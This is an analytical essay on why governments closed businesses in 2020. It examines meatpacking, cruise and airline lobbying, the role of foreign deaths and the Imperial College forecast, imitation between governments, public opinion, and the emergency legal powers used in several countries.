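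The organisations that the pandemic hit hardest rated their influence at 4.8 in 2020, while the least affected rated theirs at 2.4. In a summary from the University of Copenhagen, Junk sees this as a good sign of how political representation worked under pressure. But the hardest-hit organisations were no more likely to get the policies they wanted, and if anything were slightly less satisfied with what governments did. A hotel association, for example, might have had many meetings with ministers while its members stayed closed.

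These scores are the organisations' own judgements, and lobbyists have a professional interest in believing they are effective. The questions covered health rules and rescue packages as well as closures. A business group that scored highly may have failed to get an exemption but won a generous grant, so the 0.7-point gap between business and citizens' groups does not measure success in staying open.

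### American meatpacking

The evidence on how American meat companies lobbied is much better. The US House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis obtained more than 151,000 pages of documents, including emails between companies, trade associations and officials. The Democratic majority's staff report, *Now to Get Rid of Those Pesky Health Departments!* (2022), is scathing about the Trump administration, and its conclusions are partisan. But the emails it quotes are strong evidence of what the companies asked for and when.

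Four meatpacking companies control about 85% of the American beef market, and four control about 70% of the pork market. Their employees work close together on fast production lines, where a respiratory virus spreads easily.

Meat companies first sought protection from general lockdown orders. On 18 March 2020 an industry representative asked Mindy Brashears, the Department of Agriculture's head of food safety, for federal guidance exempting meat plants from quarantines and curfews. The industry also signed a public letter that day asking for "critical infrastructure" status, which the Department of Homeland Security recommended the next day. Any government would probably have put food on its list of critical industries, so the lobbying may have made little difference at this stage.

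In April workers at meat plants were falling ill, and state and local officials were pressing individual plants to close, regardless of what the federal list recommended. On 11 April an industry representative complained that the industry's friends in the Department of Agriculture and the vice president's office could not stop these officials. The same day Ken Sullivan, the chief executive of the pork producer Smithfield, emailed his counterpart at Tyson, another of the largest meat companies, to propose a presidential order.

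Tyson's lawyers had a draft presidential order by 13 April. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industries important to national defence and emergencies. The companies wanted the order to keep plants open and to protect them from lawsuits by workers who caught the virus. Their trade association sent the draft to the Department of Agriculture on 21 April, and over the next few days company executives spoke to the president's chief of staff. On 28 April, 17 days after the process began, President Trump signed an order that used the same law and main arguments as Tyson's draft.

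The industry argued publicly that closing plants would leave Americans without meat. On 12 April, Sullivan warned that closing a Smithfield plant was pushing the country "perilously close to the edge" in its meat supply. Three days later, Smithfield asked industry representatives to say that there was plenty of meat, enough to export. Companies had 622 million pounds of frozen pork in storage at the end of March, well above the usual level, and pork exports in April were higher than in any of the previous three Aprils.

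The claim that the country was about to run short of meat was at best a serious exaggeration. Industry representatives looked for shortages and couldn't find any. Pork and beef production did slow briefly that spring, and some towns may have had empty shelves even though the national stock was large.

The companies defend their conduct. In Fortune's *Trump officials, meat companies knew workers were at risk for COVID-19* (2022), Smithfield said it had spent more than $900 million to protect workers and was right to share its concerns with officials. Tyson said it had worked closely with the Trump and Biden administrations and with state and local officials.

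The order was weaker than the companies had hoped. It did not override state and local health officials unless the Department of Agriculture took further legal steps. In May the department tried to use the law to keep open a Milwaukee plant run by Cargill, another large meat company. City and state officials challenged its authority, and Cargill employees wrote afterwards that the department could not defend its position.

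A similar dispute followed in Merced County, California, where an outbreak at a Foster Farms chicken plant infected at least 392 workers and killed eight. In August, the county ordered the plant to suspend operations. Brashears called the county's health officials, and her office told them that the law did not allow them to shut the plant. The department later dropped its objection and asked only for a 48-hour extension. The plant suspended operations on 31 August.

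Many companies still behaved as though the order protected them, and some officials may have hesitated to challenge it. At the five largest companies the subcommittee examined, more than 59,000 workers caught the virus in the first year of the pandemic and at least 269 died. Nobody knows how many of these infections closing more plants would have prevented, since some workers would have caught the virus at home. The companies could also have kept plants open and reduced the risk by spacing workers further apart and slowing the lines.

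### Cruise lines

The cruise industry was also large and well organised, but it stayed closed in the United States for more than a year. According to SCOTUSblog, most cruise ships had already stopped sailing voluntarily when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, halted the rest in March 2020. The order was therefore barely an override in its first weeks, but it became one later, when companies wanted to sail again and had willing passengers.

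At the end of October 2020, the CDC replaced its ban on cruises with a conditional sailing order. Operators had to run trial voyages and meet health standards before they could carry passengers again, in limited numbers, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Court Lifts CDC Cruise Ship Restrictions* (2021). The CDC later let ships skip the trial voyages if at least 95% of passengers and nearly all crew were vaccinated. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Appeals Court Sides With CDC Over Florida on COVID Rules* (2021) reports that the CDC began approving some cruises only in May 2021, after lengthy talks with the industry.

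Florida, where cruises are an important part of the economy, sued the federal government in April 2021. In June Judge Steven Merryday ruled that the state was likely to win. According to the Network for Public Health Law's *State of Florida v. Becerra, et al*, he found that the CDC had exceeded its legal authority and had failed to consider vaccination rates, the successful return of cruises abroad and less restrictive alternatives. Law360's *Fla. Wins Injunction In CDC Fight Over COVID Cruise Edicts* quotes his objection that the agency had never before halted "an entire multi-billion-dollar industry nationwide" for so long.

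An appeals court sided with the CDC in July, about ten minutes before the judge's decision was due to take effect. It reversed itself within days, refusing on 23 July to suspend the decision, according to *Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2021), a Liberty Justice Center filing in another case. The CDC's rules for ships sailing from Florida became recommendations. By then the industry had spent 16 months under federal restrictions. Florida said in its filings that only five of the 65 ships sailing from the state had permission to carry passengers again.

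The courts eventually helped the cruise industry, but only after 16 months, when vaccines were widely available. For a company with idle ships and interest to pay, a legal victory that late is worth far less than an exemption in the first week.

### Airlines and borders

Border closures hurt airlines even when governments let them fly, because airlines needed passengers whom the other country would admit. Exemptions were difficult to win because an airline that persuaded its own government to open a route still depended on the government at the other end. Airlines and tourism firms could not stop most governments from restricting international travel.

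The British airlines had more success against a later restriction. From 8 June 2020 the government required almost everyone arriving from abroad to isolate for 14 days. British Airways, easyJet and Ryanair sued on 12 June (Fortune, 2020) and warned that the rule would destroy thousands of jobs. The timing was especially bad because lockdowns were easing and people were starting to book summer holidays.

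The airlines argued that the quarantine was disproportionate and that the government had not consulted properly. Their lawyer told the High Court that the quarantine was stricter than the rules at the height of lockdown, according to City AM's *Quarantine legal challenge begins as measures scrapped for 60 countries*. On 3 July, just before the hearing began, the transport secretary announced that travellers from more than 50 countries would no longer have to isolate. Within hours, British Airways agreed to drop the case once the government published the details, BNN Bloomberg (2020) reported.

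The exemptions gave the airlines a partial victory after less than four weeks. The quarantine remained for arrivals from the United States, a valuable market for British Airways, and the airlines called the list of exempt countries only "a first step", according to Business Recorder's *Airlines end legal challenge to UK quarantine policy*. The lawsuit may have made ministers act sooner, but hotels, tour operators and people who wanted a holiday were asking for the same change. The government changed the rule before the court could decide, so the case doesn't show whether the airlines would have won.

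### Whether being indispensable mattered more than being rich

Whether an industry stayed open depended partly on whether it could argue that people needed its product during a lockdown, not on wealth alone. Laundromats were far poorer than cruise lines, but they got on the federal list within weeks because they could argue that people still needed clean clothes. Coal companies made a similar argument about electricity for hospitals, and meatpackers about food. Cruises were not a necessity, and cruise lines, like airlines, could mostly point to lost jobs and revenue. Governments can compensate an industry for those losses, as several later did when they rescued airlines, but money can't replace missing electricity or food.

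Money and organisation mattered more where the public's need was unclear. Every American state let grocers stay open, whether or not they had donated to the governor. Donations were linked to exemptions among industries that federal guidance did not mention. In Italy, few people needed the products of non-essential factories that month, but the owners had a powerful federation, and the factories stayed open for two weeks after the shops closed. Some then got permits to operate.

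But officials rewarded convincing claims to be indispensable, whether or not they were true. The meat companies warned of a shortage while their freezers were full, and the Italian prefecture had to ask the employers' federation whether the federation's own members deserved exemptions. Officials with a few days to decide depend on what industries tell them, and a large company can afford to hire people to make its case. Wealth therefore probably helped firms appear essential, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

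These examples also come from lobbying that reporters or investigators noticed. An industry that got its exemption with one phone call would have left little trace, so the comparison probably leaves out industries that succeeded quietly.

Who made the decision also mattered. Meatpackers dealt with the USDA, whose job includes promoting agriculture, and one of their representatives wrote in March 2020 that they were fortunate to have it as their main regulator. Cruise lines dealt with the CDC, whose job is to control disease. The meat industry's own defeats suggest that this difference was important. Foster Farms could claim to be feeding the country, just as other meat companies did, and it had the same allies in Washington. But county health officials had the power to close its plant, and they did so after counting eight deaths there.

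## Visible deaths, forecasts and imitation

Few of the national governments that closed businesses in March 2020 had evidence as direct as the deaths at Foster Farms. The claim that visible deaths made the lockdowns possible can refer to deaths at home, abroad, or in a model's forecast.

A death is visible here if ministers and voters know about it when they decide and blame it on the threat. Deaths abroad can be as visible as deaths at home. On the night of 18 March, army lorries carried coffins out of Bergamo because the local crematorium could not keep up, and people around the world saw the pictures. People see forecast deaths only as numbers and have to trust whoever produced them.

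Predictions based on the lockdowns depend on whether governments act only after deaths at home, or whether deaths abroad or a forecast can be enough. If deaths abroad are enough, one badly hit country can prompt the rest to act. If a forecast is enough, governments can act before anyone dies.

### Deaths at home

The table shows roughly how many deaths officials had reported when each government made its decision. Testing was scarce, so the true numbers were higher, but ministers and voters had only the official ones.

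| Place | Decision | Deaths reported | Per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | Sealed off, 23 January | 17 | 2 |
| Italy | National lockdown announced, 9 March | 463 | 8 |
| France | Lockdown announced, 16 March | 148 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | Lockdown announced, 23 March | 335 | 5 |
| India | Lockdown announced, 24 March | about 10 | 0.01 |
| New Zealand | Lockdown began, 25 March | 0 | 0 |
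| Sweden | Restaurants limited to table service, 24 March | just under 40 | 4 |
| Brazil | President called for reopening, 24 March | 46 | 0.2 |

New Zealand closed its non-essential businesses four days before its first recorded death. When Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern announced the lockdown on 23 March, she said the country had 102 cases, but "so did Italy once". She warned that tens of thousands of New Zealanders could die if the virus spread unchecked. India had about ten deaths among 1.3 billion people when Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced its lockdown, so almost nobody could have known a victim. Modi told Indians that even Italy and the United States, with some of the best health services in the world, had failed to contain the virus.

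Speeches are imperfect evidence of motive, because leaders give the reasons they expect to persuade people. But the leaders of New Zealand and India evidently thought that foreign deaths would persuade voters who had seen few or none at home. A strict national closure therefore did not require deaths at home. Hale and colleagues found that most governments tightened their rules before their country's tenth COVID-19 death, so New Zealand and India were not unusual.

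Deaths at home were not enough to bring about a lockdown either. Sweden had about twice as many reported deaths per head when it restricted restaurants as France had when President Emmanuel Macron announced a lockdown. By the end of April, Sweden had reported more than 2,500 deaths, about 250 per million people, and most of its businesses were still open. Swedish law limited what the government could order, but ministers and health officials also preferred milder rules.

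Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, campaigned against closures. In a televised address on 24 March, he said that catching the virus would be no worse for him than "a little flu" and called for schools and businesses to reopen. When a reporter asked him on 28 April about the official death toll, which had passed 5,000, he replied, "So what?" Several state governors had meanwhile imposed their own closures. São Paulo's governor ordered non-essential businesses to shut from the day of Bolsonaro's address.

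The governors and the president saw the same deaths. Visible deaths gave politicians who wanted to close businesses a strong argument, but a leader could still reject it.

### What Report 9 modelled

The best-known forecast of the pandemic came from Imperial College London on 16 March. In *Report 9*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) adapted a computer simulation they had developed to plan for influenza. They used census and other data to place simulated people in households, schools and workplaces across Great Britain and the United States. In the simulation, about a third of infections happened in households, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third in the wider community.

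The simulation depended mainly on two numbers. From the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, the team assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others. From Chinese data, adjusted for the age of the British population, they estimated that 0.9% of infected people would die. If neither governments nor individuals did anything, 81% of the population would catch the virus. For Great Britain, with about 65 million people, a rough calculation gives:

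65 million × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 474,000 deaths

The full simulation projected 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. These totals did not include additional deaths from hospitals running out of room.

Ferguson and colleagues then compared two strategies. One, mitigation, would slow the epidemic without stopping it. The best version combined isolating people with symptoms, quarantining their households and keeping people over 70 away from others. This would halve deaths, to about 250,000 in Great Britain and 1.1 to 1.2 million in the United States, but patients at the peak would still need at least eight times as many hospital beds as either country could provide.

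Suppression would push the average number of people each patient infected below one, so the epidemic would shrink. The strictest version combined isolating cases, quarantining households, social distancing by the whole population, and closing schools and universities. Distancing and school closures would start when weekly admissions to intensive care passed a set level and stop when they fell to a quarter of it. This would cut British deaths over two years to between 8,700 and 39,000, depending on how early the restrictions started. But distancing would be in force for 71% to 78% of the time until a vaccine arrived, which might take 18 months or more.

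The forecast offered less support for closing workplaces than its reputation suggests. The simulation assumed that social distancing by the whole population would cut contacts at work by 25% and contacts outside home, school and work by 75%. Ferguson and colleagues mentioned a stricter policy, a complete lockdown that also stopped people going to work, but did not simulate it. It's hard to see how social contacts could fall by three-quarters with the pubs open, so the results did support closing venues. But they included no estimate of how many lives closing a steelworks would save. The team also left out the economic costs, which they described as enormous.

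### How the forecast reached London and Washington

The British government had the results before the public did. The Imperial College London team shared them with the government's scientific advisory group, its chief scientific and medical advisers, the health service and Downing Street in the days before ministers announced restrictions on 16 March, according to *Modelling the COVID-19 pandemic to underpin national and international policy*, a statement the university prepared for a national assessment of research. A university has an incentive to overstate its influence in such a document, but the timing is consistent with this account.

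The headline number was not new, however. *Johnson listened to his scientists*, a Reuters investigation carried by Eastern Eye, reports that a committee of modellers advising the government had warned on 2 March of more than 500,000 deaths. Ministers therefore had a forecast of that size three weeks before they ordered people to stay at home.

Between the two dates, estimates of hospital demand rose sharply. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that they had concluded only in the last few days that mitigation would overwhelm the hospitals. They had doubled the earlier planning estimate of demand for intensive care, based on patients' experience in Italy and Britain, and the health service had become more certain about how many beds it could add. The forecast was alarming partly because of evidence from Italian hospitals, so ministers who acted on it were also responding indirectly to illness and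 deaths abroad.

The forecast's influence in Washington is less certain. Axios' *Dire new report forces U.S. and U.K. to change course on coronavirus* (2020) cites a *New York Times* report that the Imperial team had shared projections with the White House task force about a week before publication and sent an early copy over the weekend. On Monday 16 March, the White House advised Americans to avoid bars, restaurants and gatherings of ten or more people. American officials told the *Times* that the forecast had influenced the decision, according to a summary by KFF, a health policy organisation. But Ferguson said in SouthGATV's *US, UK coronavirus strategies shifted following UK epidemiologists’ ominous report* that the task force had received the document late on Sunday afternoon and that he did not know how much it had affected the decision.

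The American measures were also only advice. Macron announced the French lockdown on the day the forecast came out, and the American federal government never ordered one, although Joppke lists both countries, along with Britain, as declaring lockdowns within days of the forecast. French ministers may have heard the results earlier, since one of their scientific advisers had worked in Ferguson's laboratory. Italy and Spain locked down before the forecast was published, so it cannot have been necessary for a lockdown.

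### Was the forecast wrong?

Joppke argues that governments should have distrusted the forecast. It had not gone through peer review, and he describes it as free of empirical evidence. He adds that Ferguson had overestimated British deaths from swine flu in 2009 by a factor of 80 and predicted 136,000 deaths from the human form of mad cow disease, which killed 178 people.

Some of this criticism is mistaken. The forecast was based on evidence, though the evidence was thin and recent. The team took the virus's growth rate and severity from Chinese data and calibrated the start of the epidemic to deaths in Britain and the United States. The figure of 136,000 deaths was the top of a published range that started at 63, not a prediction of the toll, and the actual toll fell within that range, though a range that wide would have been of little use to a minister.

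Swedish health experts raised a better objection. Joppke quotes one who said that the Imperial model contained so much uncertainty that they did not consider its scenario realistic. Ferguson and colleagues acknowledged very large uncertainties about how the virus spread, how well the measures would work and how far people would change their behaviour unprompted. They estimated that between 0.4% and 1.4% of infected people would die. They still called suppression the only viable strategy, because hospitals in the model ran out of beds under a wide range of assumptions.

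Critics also point to what happened in Sweden, where the same modellers had predicted an unprecedented loss of life without a lockdown, according to an opinion article in UnHerd (2025). Defenders reply that the largest forecasts described what would happen if nobody responded at all, and that this never happened. In their paper on Britain and the United States, Ferguson and colleagues wrote that it was unlikely there would be neither controls nor spontaneous changes in behaviour. Swedes did respond. Andersen and colleagues found that spending in Sweden fell by about a quarter.

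This reply is correct, but it weakens any justification for a lockdown order that relied on the 510,000 figure. If people would have stayed at home anyway, a lockdown should be compared with a frightened public taking its own precautions, and the publication contains no estimate of deaths in that case. The 250,000 figure is a fairer comparison because it assumes a substantial response, but it still describes a fixed set of policies rather than what people would have done as deaths mounted. Whether lockdowns saved many lives is a separate dispute.

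The critics' complaint that the results were not computed reliably is weaker. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, comes with files that let other researchers reproduce the British results. The files have a certificate from CODECHECK, a scheme that checks whether code produces the published results. Reproducing the results does not show that the model's assumptions were sound.

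Whether ministers believed the forecast matters more for explaining why governments closed businesses than whether it was right. British ministers believed it by the middle of March, while Swedish officials did not.

### Governments that copied their neighbours

Governments could also watch what other governments did. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) examines when 36 OECD countries adopted five nationwide measures: closing schools, closing workplaces, cancelling public events, restricting movement inside the country and running public information campaigns. Almost 80% of the countries adopted the same four measures within two weeks in March, although their epidemics, hospitals and populations differed widely.

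To explain the timing, Sebhatu and colleagues used Oxford's data for 15 January to 30 March. For each country they followed the days from its first confirmed case and asked what made it more likely to adopt a measure on a given day, if it had not done so already. In simplified form, the model is:

daily rate of adoption = baseline rate × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a characteristic of the country on that day, such as its deaths per head, its hospital beds or the number of countries in its region that had already adopted the measure. Each β describes how strongly that characteristic speeds up or delays adoption. For earlier adoptions in the region, exp(β) was 1.32, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.13 to 1.54. Each additional country in the region that had adopted a measure was therefore associated with a 32% higher rate of adoption. With three such countries, the rate was 1.32³, or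 about 2.3, times as high as with none.

A country's own deaths predicted very little about how quickly it acted. Countries with more deaths per head seemed, if anything, to act more slowly, although the estimate was very imprecise. They should have acted faster if governments had been reacting mainly to deaths at home. Countries with more hospital beds acted more slowly and densely populated ones acted faster, as expected if governments gave some weight to their own countries' risks.

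The influence of neighbours also appeared when the researchers looked at workplace closures alone. More democratic countries were slower to close workplaces and schools, but across all the measures they were more sensitive to what their neighbours did. This is plausible because elected governments have to defend their decisions to voters, and once neighbouring countries have closed businesses, closing becomes easier to defend and staying open becomes harder.

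Neighbouring countries also share travellers, newspapers and often the same stage of an epidemic, so they might act at the same time without copying one another. Sebhatu and colleagues tried to rule this out by controlling for deaths or confirmed cases, but official counts in early March missed most infections, so their estimate probably still includes some effect of the shared danger. They also found that adoptions in the same region had a stronger effect than adoptions across the whole OECD, but both imitation and a virus that reaches nearby countries first would produce this pattern.

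School closures are particularly weak evidence of copying. *The value conflict between freedom and security* points out that national pandemic plans already included them, so governments may have just followed their plans. One of the five measures behind the 80% figure was an information campaign, so the figure does not show what share of countries closed their businesses.

Later work strengthens the case that governments imitated each other. *Decision-Making in the Dark* (2025), by Curini, Daniele and Stanig, follows OECD countries until March 2022. According to Poliscidata's *Countries Imitated COVID Tightening—But Not Reopenings*, governments copied each other when they tightened rules but not when they relaxed them. If neighbours had tightened rules together only because they shared an epidemic, they should also have relaxed them together.

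Imitation can't explain the first lockdowns. China had no other country's lockdown to copy in January, and Italy had no European one in March. Imitation also doesn't explain why Sweden did not follow Denmark. The OECD data do not show why governments followed one another. They may have learned that closures worked, feared blame for being slow, or found that a neighbour's decision made their own easier to justify to the public.

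Ferguson's recollection, which Joppke quotes, fits the imitation explanation. The British scientists had assumed that Europeans would never accept what China, a communist one-party state, had done. "And then Italy did it," he said. "And we realized we could." On this account, the change in March came partly from the scientists' new view of what people in a democracy would accept.

### What voters wanted

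Opinion polls suggest that governments could impose strict measures without losing public support. In Britain, a YouGov poll the day after Johnson announced the lockdown found that 93% of people supported it. In Italy, the research institute Demos put approval of the government's measures in March at over 90%. In April the public relations company Edelman asked people in 11 countries, including Britain, whether governments should put saving lives or restarting the economy first. About two-thirds chose saving lives, even if it meant more economic damage.

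Majorities that large left employers few voters to appeal to. Support on this scale did not last, however, and polls taken after an order can't show what people would have demanded without one, because closing the country itself suggests to people that the danger is serious. Joppke quotes the German economics minister, Peter Altmaier, describing lockdown as a signal of how dramatic the situation was.

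Bol, Giani and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of COVID‐19 lockdowns on political support*, measured how much political support leaders gained from locking down. Their survey of about 1,000 people in each of 15 western European countries happened to be running in March. Seven of these countries locked down during the fieldwork, so they compared people who answered just before the lockdown with those who answered just after. The two groups were similar in age, education and political outlook.

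Lockdown raised the share of people intending to vote for the prime minister's or president's party by about 4 percentage points, and trust in government by about 3% of the scale. The estimated effect of deaths was slightly negative but not significant. Bol and colleagues conclude that citizens rewarded leaders for a necessary decision rather than supporting them out of fear.

They also repeated the analysis for workplace closures instead of full lockdowns and found no effect. Voters apparently rewarded leaders for the dramatic order to stay at home, but not for closing firms alone. Closing firms didn't measurably reduce leaders' support either, which may have been enough for a minister to resist pressure from employers.

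Researchers disagree about why political trust rose. *Political trust during the Covid‐19 pandemic* (2021) uses a Dutch household survey from March 2020 and finds that trust was already rising before the lockdown. Once the analysis allows for that trend, the effect of the lockdown disappears, while rising infections still predict higher trust. These results cover only one country, but they weaken the claim that voters were rewarding the lockdown. Under either explanation, leaders had little reason to fear that a lockdown would make them unpopular that month.

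Leaders could even benefit from another country's lockdown. *Crisis signaling* (De Vries, Bakker and colleagues, 2021) used a survey that was running in France, Germany, Poland and Spain when Italy announced its national lockdown. The share of respondents who felt close to a governing party was 4.4 percentage points higher after the announcement. The result was similar when the researchers counted only answers given before each country's own lockdown, so domestic closures don't explain it.

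The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 1 to 8 points, because only 488 of the 5,303 respondents answered after the Italian announcement. Support for prime ministers' parties had also started to rise a few days earlier. De Vries and colleagues suggest that people turned to their governments because the news from Italy made them anxious. Their survey did not measure anxiety, but Google searches for "lockdown" jumped in all four countries, while searches for "intensive care unit" showed no clear pattern. People seem to have noticed the Italian decision without looking into how well their own hospitals would cope.

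### Which deaths moved governments

The evidence best supports the explanation that European governments locked down in response to deaths abroad, in a country that voters and ministers could compare with their own. The location of the deaths mattered more than their number. China had reported nearly 3,000 deaths by the start of March, and no European government had yet closed its whole country. Italy had reported 463 when it locked down, and most of Europe followed within two weeks. The virus was also spreading faster in the rest of Europe by then, so the Italian deaths can't fully explain the lockdowns that followed.

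The influence of Italy's deaths on other governments is hard to separate from the influence of its lockdown. In the same week, those governments saw hospitals overwhelmed in a rich democracy and saw Italy close its businesses while keeping public support. New Zealand and India could lock down when they had few or no deaths of their own because Italy had provided both a warning and a precedent. China is the exception, since its authorities sealed off Wuhan in response to deaths there.

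Forecasts helped ministers see foreign deaths as a domestic problem by estimating when their own hospitals would fill up and giving them a figure to cite to colleagues who wanted to wait. They seem to have had less influence on their own. Britain did not lock down after the warning of 2 March, and the version two weeks later was more persuasive partly because Italian patients had shown how much intensive care the disease required. Every government that closed businesses in 2020 could point to people who had already died of the disease, so the year offers no example of a government that did so on a forecast alone.

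## Legal powers that already existed

Most governments that closed businesses in March 2020 relied at least partly on laws already in force. A standing emergency power is a law, passed in advance, that lets ministers, a governor or a health official impose restrictions as soon as they decide that a certain kind of danger exists. Legislators debate it in ordinary times, when business owners have little reason to pay attention to a public health bill. In an emergency, the order takes effect immediately, and opponents whose businesses have already closed must persuade a parliamentary majority or a judge to undo it.

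Without a standing power, a government has to make new law, and each stage gives opponents a chance to delay or amend it. *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm* (Henning and Grosz, 2020), a briefing for Wisconsin's legislature, puts the minimum time for a new emergency rule in that state at about two weeks. An ordinary rule often takes more than a year. The American meat companies got their presidential order in only slightly more than two weeks.

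Courts may take months to decide whether a government has a power it appears to have, and until then the appearance is usually enough to make businesses comply. When Boris Johnson told pubs to close, opening did not become an offence until the following afternoon, when the health secretary made the regulations. The regulations for the full lockdown came three days after Johnson announced it, so an English clothes shop that opened the morning after the announcement would have broken no regulation.

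In August 2020, months after New Zealand's first lockdown had ended, the country's High Court ruled in *Borrowdale v Director-General of Health* that for the first nine days of that lockdown officials had told people to stay at home without the legal power to require it. But the court upheld the order that closed business premises.

A firm that suspects an order is invalid still has good reason to obey it. By staying open, the firm would gain only a few days' takings from its remaining customers, and it would risk a fine and perhaps its licence if the order turned out to be valid.

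### What the laws allowed

The government imposed England's lockdown under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. Parliament rewrote part of the Act in 2008, after the SARS outbreak, because the old rules dated from the nineteenth century. Section 45C lets a minister make regulations to control the spread of infection, including restrictions on "persons, things or premises". Both Houses of Parliament must normally approve the stricter kinds of regulation in draft. If the minister declares the matter urgent, the regulations take effect at once and lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approve them. Long parliamentary breaks don't count towards the 28 days. Even if the regulations lapse, anything officials did under them remains valid, and the minister may make new ones.

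Simon Dolan, whose British businesses included one that leased planes to airlines, challenged the regulations in court. His lawyers argued that the Act let a minister impose only the kind of restriction that a magistrate can place on a person or group, not confine a whole population. The Court of Appeal rejected this in *R (Dolan and others) v SSHSC and another* (2020) because Parliament had changed the law precisely to deal with epidemics and the wording of section 45C "could not be broader". His lawyers also pointed to the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, an emergency law with its own timetable for parliamentary scrutiny. The judges replied that ministers may have had a choice of laws but did not have to use that one.

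Dolan also claimed that the regulations had interfered with his property. A High Court judge had already found it far more likely that other countries' flight restrictions, or passengers' fears, had damaged the leasing business. An owner who sues over a closure has to separate the losses caused by the order from those caused by the epidemic, as economists do.

The Italian government used decree-laws, which take effect immediately but lapse unless parliament converts them into ordinary law within 60 days. A decree-law of 23 February 2020 allowed the authorities to take any suitable measure to contain the virus. Prime Minister Conte then issued his own decrees under it, which needed no parliamentary vote. Italian lawyers objected that the permission was so open-ended that it set no limit at all. On 25 March the government replaced most of the first decree-law with a second, which listed the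 permitted measures and limited each to 30 days, renewable. By then Conte had already closed the shops and ordered non-essential factories to close.

In October 2021, Italy's Constitutional Court rejected the argument that the second decree-law behind Conte's decrees had handed parliament's lawmaking power to the prime minister. *Restricción intensa versus suspensión de derechos fundamentales en situaciones de emergencia* (Garrido López, 2026) cites a February 2021 judgment as upholding the restrictions, but that case dealt less directly with the decrees. It was mainly about whether the region of Valle d'Aosta could set looser rules than the national ones.

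American governors relied on state emergency laws and on the police power, a state's general authority to protect health, safety and welfare. The leading precedent was *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), in which the US Supreme Court upheld a five-dollar fine on a man who refused a smallpox vaccination. The case did not involve business closures, but the Court said that a community may protect itself against an epidemic, and that judges should step in only if a measure has no real connection with public health or plainly violates constitutional rights.

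By 23 March 2020, at least 24 governors had formally closed businesses or designated essential ones, according to a National Governors Association memo to governors' offices, *Overview of State Actions on Business Closure and Personal Movement Restrictions* (2020). The association's lawyers found little precedent for closures beyond a 1919 ruling that upheld them in Arizona during the influenza pandemic and some cases about bathhouses during the AIDS epidemic. Their closest analogy for the distinction between essential and non-essential businesses was a 2008 ruling about "nonessential" roads in national forests. They still expected most business owners to lose in court, but warned that challenges would become more likely the longer closures lasted.

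### Japan and Sweden

Japan is the best test of whether governments needed the power to force businesses to close. Under a 2012 law on pandemic influenza, which parliament extended to COVID-19 in March 2020, prefectural governors could ask businesses to close once the prime minister had declared an emergency. If an owner refused without good reason, the governor could issue a formal instruction and publish the business's name, but could not fine anyone. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe declared an emergency in Tokyo, Osaka and five other prefectures on 7 April and extended it to the whole country on 16 April.

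Most businesses that governors asked to close did so. Department stores and cinemas shut, and many restaurants stopped serving early in the evening. The best-known resistance came from pachinko parlours, gambling halls with pinball-like machines. On 24 April Osaka's governor published the names of several parlours that had stayed open. Some then closed, while others drew extra customers because of the publicity. By early May only a small minority of parlours nationwide were still open.

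Owners had several reasons to comply. Tokyo offered up to one million yen, about $9,000, to smaller firms that closed. Neighbours left hostile notes on shops that stayed open. Few customers were coming anyway. Pachinko parlours also depend on the police for their licences, so their owners might hesitate to antagonise the authorities even when the law imposed no fine.

These reasons matter for deciding whether the closures were an override. If a restaurant owner closed because Tokyo's payment was worth more than the little business left, the owner chose to close. A parlour owner who closed only after the governor published the parlour's name probably did so unwillingly. Governors could therefore override some firms without formal compulsion, but Japan's experience doesn't reliably show how many would have stayed open if trade had been normal.

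Business interests also influenced which firms received a request. The national government and Tokyo argued for several days over the list, and barbers stayed open although Tokyo had wanted to include them.

Requests also seem to have become less effective with time. In February 2021 parliament introduced fines of up to 300,000 yen for businesses that defied an order during an emergency. The change suggests that parliament had chosen not to impose penalties in 2020, although commentators often assumed that the post-war constitution ruled them out. In March 2021 Tokyo used the new law to issue an order against the restaurant chain Global-Dining, which had refused to close its restaurants early. The company sued for a symbolic 104 yen. In May 2022 the Tokyo District Court awarded no damages but found the order unlawful, because the city had not shown that it was necessary with only days of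 the emergency left.

Sweden is weaker evidence than it first appears. In March 2020 the Swedish government could ban large public gatherings, and the Public Health Agency could make restaurants serve customers only at tables, but no law let ministers order a general closure of shops and restaurants. Parliament gave ministers that power on 16 April, about two weeks after they proposed it. The power lasted until the end of June, and ministers never used it. A broader pandemic law took effect on 10 January 2021, and ministers used it mainly to limit customer numbers and opening hours.

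Sweden's lack of this power can therefore explain why its shops stayed open in March and early April 2020, but not why they stayed open afterwards. Sweden's parliament also showed how quickly legislators can act when they agree. France's government locked the country down on 17 March under an existing health law and a legal doctrine covering exceptional circumstances, before parliament created a new "state of health emergency" on 23 March. A standing power saves perhaps two weeks for a government that wants to close businesses and has parliament's support. Those two weeks matter when an epidemic doubles every few days, and employers could otherwise have used them to lobby against a bill.

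### Courts that removed or narrowed the powers

Governments lost some important cases, usually because an official had used the wrong law or procedure. The last case in the table concerns an eviction ban rather than a closure, but the ban was also a pandemic order that imposed costs on businesses.

| Measure and date of ruling | Power used | Defect | How long the measure had run |
|---|---|---|---|
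| Wisconsin stay-at-home order, 13 May 2020 | State law on communicable diseases | The health secretary skipped the rule-making procedure and exceeded the law | 7 weeks, including an earlier order |
| Michigan emergency orders, 2 October 2020 | Emergency laws of 1945 and 1976 | The legislature had not extended the emergency, and the 1945 law delegated too much power | Almost 7 months |
| Spanish home confinement, 14 July 2021 | State of alarm | Confinement suspended a right, which required a different kind of emergency | About 3 months, ending a year before the ruling |
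| US ban on evictions, 26 August 2021 | Public Health Service Act 1944 | The law did not authorise such a ban | Almost 12 months |

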